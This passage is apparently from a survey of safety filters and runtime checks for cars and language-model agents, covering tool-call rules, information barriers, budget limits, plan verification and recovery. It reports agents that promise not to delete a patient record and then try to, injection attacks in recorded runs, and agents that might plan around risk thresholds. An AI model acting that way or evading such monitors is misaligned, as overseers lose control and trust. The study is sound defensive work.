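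In a milder case, a car is standing in its lane when another rolls slowly towards it. The stationary car would not cause a collision by staying where it is, but a joint constraint would require it to move if there were room. The fifth rule of RSS would also require this, since moving away harms nobody.

### Limiting the envelope to one agent's commands

A designer can avoid much of the ambiguity by writing the envelope for one agent's own commands. For the car in its proper lane, the rule could require braking at 0.5 or more whenever the gap to an oncoming car is 1.5 or less. A filter can enforce this whatever the other driver does. It is also clear which commands are the car's own. This is harder to establish for software agents that delegate tasks to one another.

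The designer gives up the guarantee about the outcome. If B never brakes, it can hit A even though A has obeyed its rule throughout. The filter guarantees only that A did its share, which may matter in court but does not protect the passengers.

The outcome is safe again if every agent has such an envelope and the shares add up to the required total, but someone has to check that they do. If two manufacturers each choose a share of 0.5 for their own cars, both cars can follow their rules and still collide, because the head-on example requires a total of 1.5. The contracts between the rover's planner and its navigator solved the same problem for components of one machine, but a single team wrote both sides of those contracts. On public roads, the shares have to come from a regulator or a common standard, and they don't restrain a driver who ignores them.

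A rule about an agent's own conduct may also depend on history. Under RSS, two cars that were side by side and drifted too close must stop moving sideways, whereas a car that came up too close behind another in the same lane must brake. Both histories can lead to the same positions and speeds, so a filter that enforces RSS must record which distance became unsafe last.

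## Can safety envelopes be put around language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to query databases, edit files, send messages or make payments. The language model is the primary controller, each proposed tool call is a command, and a filter can check the call before it takes effect. When the model drives a machine, a conventional filter can still check the motor commands. But for an agent that acts only through software, much of what the earlier proofs relied on is missing.

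The first gap is in describing the system's state. Two numbers describe the car in front of the wall, but there is no agreed list of variables that describes a company's databases, mailboxes and staff well enough to predict the effects of an email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which may be permanent. Even recording those changes is difficult because, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out, a tool's reply may not match what happened. If a payment goes through but the tool reports an error, an agent that simply tries again pays twice. The paper proposes looking up the true state before retrying.

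Language-model agents also have no equations of motion and no equivalent of braking. If an agent stops after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one, the customer is left with no flight. Some hazards also depend on meaning. For example, whether an email reveals a secret depends on what that particular reader can learn from it.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes adapting Simplex to language models as an open question. In the paper's tests of models from 2024, some agents said they would not delete a patient's record and then tried to delete it. A check therefore has to examine the agent's tool calls, regardless of what the model writes about them.

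### Safety filters for dialogue

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) proposed extending safety filters to conversation. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless, but the child may then pick a metal one and put it in the microwave. The filter should specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child chooses one, just as a car has to brake before it reaches a wall.

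One approach treats the conversation as a game against an imagined opponent who chooses the worst behaviour the person might plausibly show. The theorem has the usual form: if the monitor accepts the starting state and the person's behaviour stays within the predicted range, the system never enters the failure set, whatever the chatbot's ordinary policy proposes.

However, the state in this theorem is the AI's internal representation of the conversation, and the failure set contains the states in which the AI judges that harm may have occurred. The theorem therefore still holds when a chatbot hurts a user with an insult it does not recognise. The proof also requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will work.

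In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built filters of this kind for simulated tasks. They trained a small language model to predict whether failure was still avoidable and to supply a safer action. When the model steered a simulated car using text descriptions of the road, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the true state failed in 13.2%. The monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback then failed to recover, so it overestimated the fallback's ability to prevent failure.

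Another monitor stopped the agent whenever it predicted an immediate collision. This ended the simulation, so few runs counted as failures, although a real car at speed would have kept moving. The agent reached its goal no more often than before. Adding a recovery policy did not help much, because the monitor raised the alarm too late.

These are success rates in simulators, and no proof supports them. The training also requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and many digital tasks lack one.

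### Rules for each tool call

A more direct approach is to write down what the agent may not do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A request to send $100 to Bob goes through if Bob is the user's son, but pauses if he is a new colleague.

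The other responses are to stop, to carry out a fixed action, or to have a language model re-examine the situation. The last puts an unverified model back into the safety mechanism.

In tests, the rules stopped more than 90% of risky code executions and all the hazardous actions in a set of household-robot tasks, and added milliseconds of delay. Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robots caught only about 71% of the hazards.

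### The information barrier

Some violations appear only across several tool calls. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a company's database and send email to outsiders. Both actions are routine, but together they can leak confidential data. A filter that scans the email may detect an account number, but it cannot detect that the agent had just read the details of a secret deal.

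They therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs,

π(A, P, s*, Σ),

where

- A is the identity of the agent,
- P is the path so far, meaning every step the agent has taken on this task,
- s* is the action it proposes next, and
- Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents.

The output is a number from 0 to 1, interpreted as the probability that the action would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output, so an auditor can reproduce each decision.

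Ordinary access control is a special case. It returns 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 otherwise. The result does not depend on P or Σ, or usually on the content of the action, so it is the same whether the agent sends the email before or after reading the secret file. Instructions in the model's prompt are not a policy in this sense, because they make violations less likely but do not block them.

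For a single agent, the remedy is the same as for the robot that had to wash before entering the clean room. The software stores one fact about the past, here the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read. The policy scores an external email by dividing that level by the top of the scale. If the scale runs to 5, an email scores 0 before the agent has read any sensitive data and 0.8 after it has read a level-4 file. The organisation decides which scores allow the action, which pause it for human approval, and which block it.

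With two agents, checking each agent's history separately is no longer enough. Suppose a bank has to keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. An advisory agent reads the deal data, which it is allowed to do, and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent does its own permitted work and replies. The advisory agent may now hold information from both the advisory and trading sides, even though neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone.

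To catch this, the policy needs Σ, the shared record that lists which agents have received data from which side of the barrier. The policy returns 1 when an agent with data from one side proposes an action that involves the other. In this case, it would stop the advisory agent from delegating the task.

This solution depends on labels that follow the data from one agent to another. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least the sensitivity level and the barrier labels should carry over when an agent delegates a task, but they list the full question of what to pass on as unsolved. The rule is also stricter than its aim requires, since it blocks the delegation even if the task has nothing to do with the deal. Some strictness of this kind is unavoidable, as with the medical records.

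When several policies apply, their scores π1, π2, … combine as 1 - (1 - π1)·(1 - π2)·… Ten policies that each return 0.1 therefore produce a combined score of 0.65, which could block an action that no single policy would block. The result is a true probability only if the policies' risks are independent and each score is accurate. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in their software are uncalibrated severity ratings.

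The paper reports no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops the policy engine the paper describes as a reference implementation. The claim that access control cannot express these rules follows from the definitions, but it would take testing to find out whether such an engine catches real leaks without stopping too much useful work.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers some evidence about a similar rule for single agents. Once an agent has read data in a session, the paper's guard requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They traced a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the guard would have paused all 29. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading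 from writing would have paused 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times (about 1.6 times per run), only nine more than the simpler rule.

All 11 extra catches came from treating web page visits as a possible way to send data out. When the researchers counted these visits as ordinary reading, the guard's total was also 18. The benefit therefore depended on how the rule's author classified one tool.

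### The shared budget

Two agents can also exceed a shared limit while each stays within its own. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of a system with a $100,000 budget, in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if the agents act at the same time without information about each other, they spend $105,000.

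Sterling's solution lets agents propose changes but not make them. A single program, the meta-agent, has access to the whole state and commits only the proposals that preserve the declared rules. If it approves the $45,000 first, it refuses the $60,000 because only $55,000 remains. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, even as a result of errors or deliberate manipulation. The proof does not cover a badly written rule, which the system would enforce anyway, and people in charge can still authorise exceptions.

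This case is close to the classical theory. The state is a number that the software maintains, and the amount left in the budget serves as h(x). It is even easier than the car because spending stops when the agent stops acting, so every state in the constraint set is also in the safe set. That would change if an agent could sign a contract with monthly payments, because the filter would have to reserve the money in advance. As with the two aircraft, the limit doesn't determine which agent should give way.

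### Verifying a plan before the agent acts

A rule that blocks a bad action may leave the agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the model write a plan before it calls any tools. An automated verifier then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can always reach an end point, and that every possible route through the plan obeys the rules.

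Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking, and only after checking that the customer has not already flown. The model's first plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if it was booked no more than 24 hours ago. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has already flown, and the model has to repair it. In the experiments, the model had up to eight retries.

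The model may still depart from a verified plan, and some plans never pass every check. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the rules and the record of earlier calls. If it blocks a call, the model can use the plan to find an alternative.

The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, and no model broke a rule in any task. The three other guardrail systems kept between 46.5% and 93% of tasks free of violations, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

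| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed within the rules, no guardrail | Completed within the rules, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The perfect record on violations is not very surprising, because the monitor blocks calls using the same formal rules that define a violation. The record shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules capture everything the airline wants. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers then checked them clause by clause against the written policy, corrected mistakes and added missing rules. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas.

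The higher completion rates in the two service benchmarks are more informative, since blocking actions can't produce them. He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict, but the third benchmark only partly supports this, because with Soteria the model completed more tasks within the rules but fewer overall.

Both the verified plans and the monitor mattered. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still broke rules 12 times when it had verified plans but no monitor. Planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to about $0.80, because the model wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The file tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria cut their cost by more than half.

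Soteria can also enforce some rules about what must happen later, such as one that requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that only blocks calls can't make the agent do this, but the verifier can reject any plan that reaches a successful end without it. The software checks again at the end of the task, which serves as the deadline.

### Fallbacks for software agents

When the filter blocks an agent's action and there is no verified plan, the agent still needs a way to respond. In *ADMITBench*, a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) count "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. They add that their framework does not inherit the formal guarantees of Simplex. Holding is safe only if the plant stays safe during the delay, and a chemical reactor that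 has lost its cooling may not.

A software agent can sometimes undo an action, a fallback that a car's controller lacks after a crash. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that plans a sequence of recovery steps before the action takes place, so that a person can inspect it before giving approval. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

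Two researchers rated 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they placed 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with the help of an AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the review. Undoing an action can also cause harm. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since.

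An email that has crossed an information barrier fails the third condition, because no backup can return the system to the safe set. The filter therefore has to block the email before it is sent.

When a tool fails and an agent has to improvise, the agent may also drop a precaution. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) presents ARGUS, which ties each precaution to the effect that requires it instead of to the agent's plan. Before the agent changes a file, ARGUS checks that an identical copy of the original exists, not just that the agent called a backup tool.

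There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 included a way to undo changes, and none reported how often recovery succeeded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that valid format, permission and reversibility are separate guarantees, so a well-formed, permitted call can still be impossible to undo.

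### The case for several layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home. Software can check in advance whether the plan disturbs residents during rest hours. But it can find out about a room closed for a clinical procedure only on the day, and it can react to a resident who steps into the corridor only while the robot is moving.

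They propose one layer for each stage and derive bounds for the whole system. If the layers work with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, all three work with a probability of at least p1 + p2 + p3 - 2, even if their failures are related. If each layer works with a probability of 99%, the bound is 97%, which allows up to 30 failures in 1,000 tasks on average. Nobody yet has a sound way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, since each step depends on earlier ones and the same instruction can lead to different plans.

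Simulations support checking a robot's actions during execution as well as beforehand. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 randomised trials of a system that does both. The system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and methods that checked only beforehand did equally well. But those methods detected none of the problems that arose during execution, while the system detected 61.3%.

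The argument is convincing for robots but weaker for an agent that only handles documents, because it has no motion for the third layer to control. Bensalem and colleagues also say a single program has the three-stage structure if it runs the three checks at three different times, so their claim is about when checks happen. Their layers do not cover messages between agents, where the information-barrier problem arises. They regard covering these messages as the most important structural extension once the problems for single agents are solved.

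### What the checks can still guarantee

As in the classical theory, a safety envelope can still block listed actions when the controller is a language-model agent. If a checker outside the model has to approve every tool call, and all calls stop when the checker fails, then no call that the rules forbid takes place, whichever model is used. The rules can also cover totals such as a budget, or stored facts such as whether the agent has read a confidential file.

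The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the checker. For agents that can run code, Kaptein and colleagues assume that the surrounding software ensures this, and they recommend restricting code execution or isolating it within the controlled environment.

Safety envelopes mostly cannot guarantee outcomes for language-model agents. The checker applies its rules to labels, so if nobody has marked a file as confidential, the policy gives an email that includes it a score of zero. Most tasks also lack a proof that each permitted action leaves an acceptable next one, so the filter may block an agent at a point where continuing and stopping both do harm. Soteria's verifier rules out dead ends in a plan, but only if the tools behave as described.

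Like the car's filter, a fixed block on a tool call works whatever the primary controller is trying to do. Risk scores with thresholds may fail if an agent plans around them. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not, which they consider reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile. They say that their method catches incidental violations but cannot anticipate strategic behavior.
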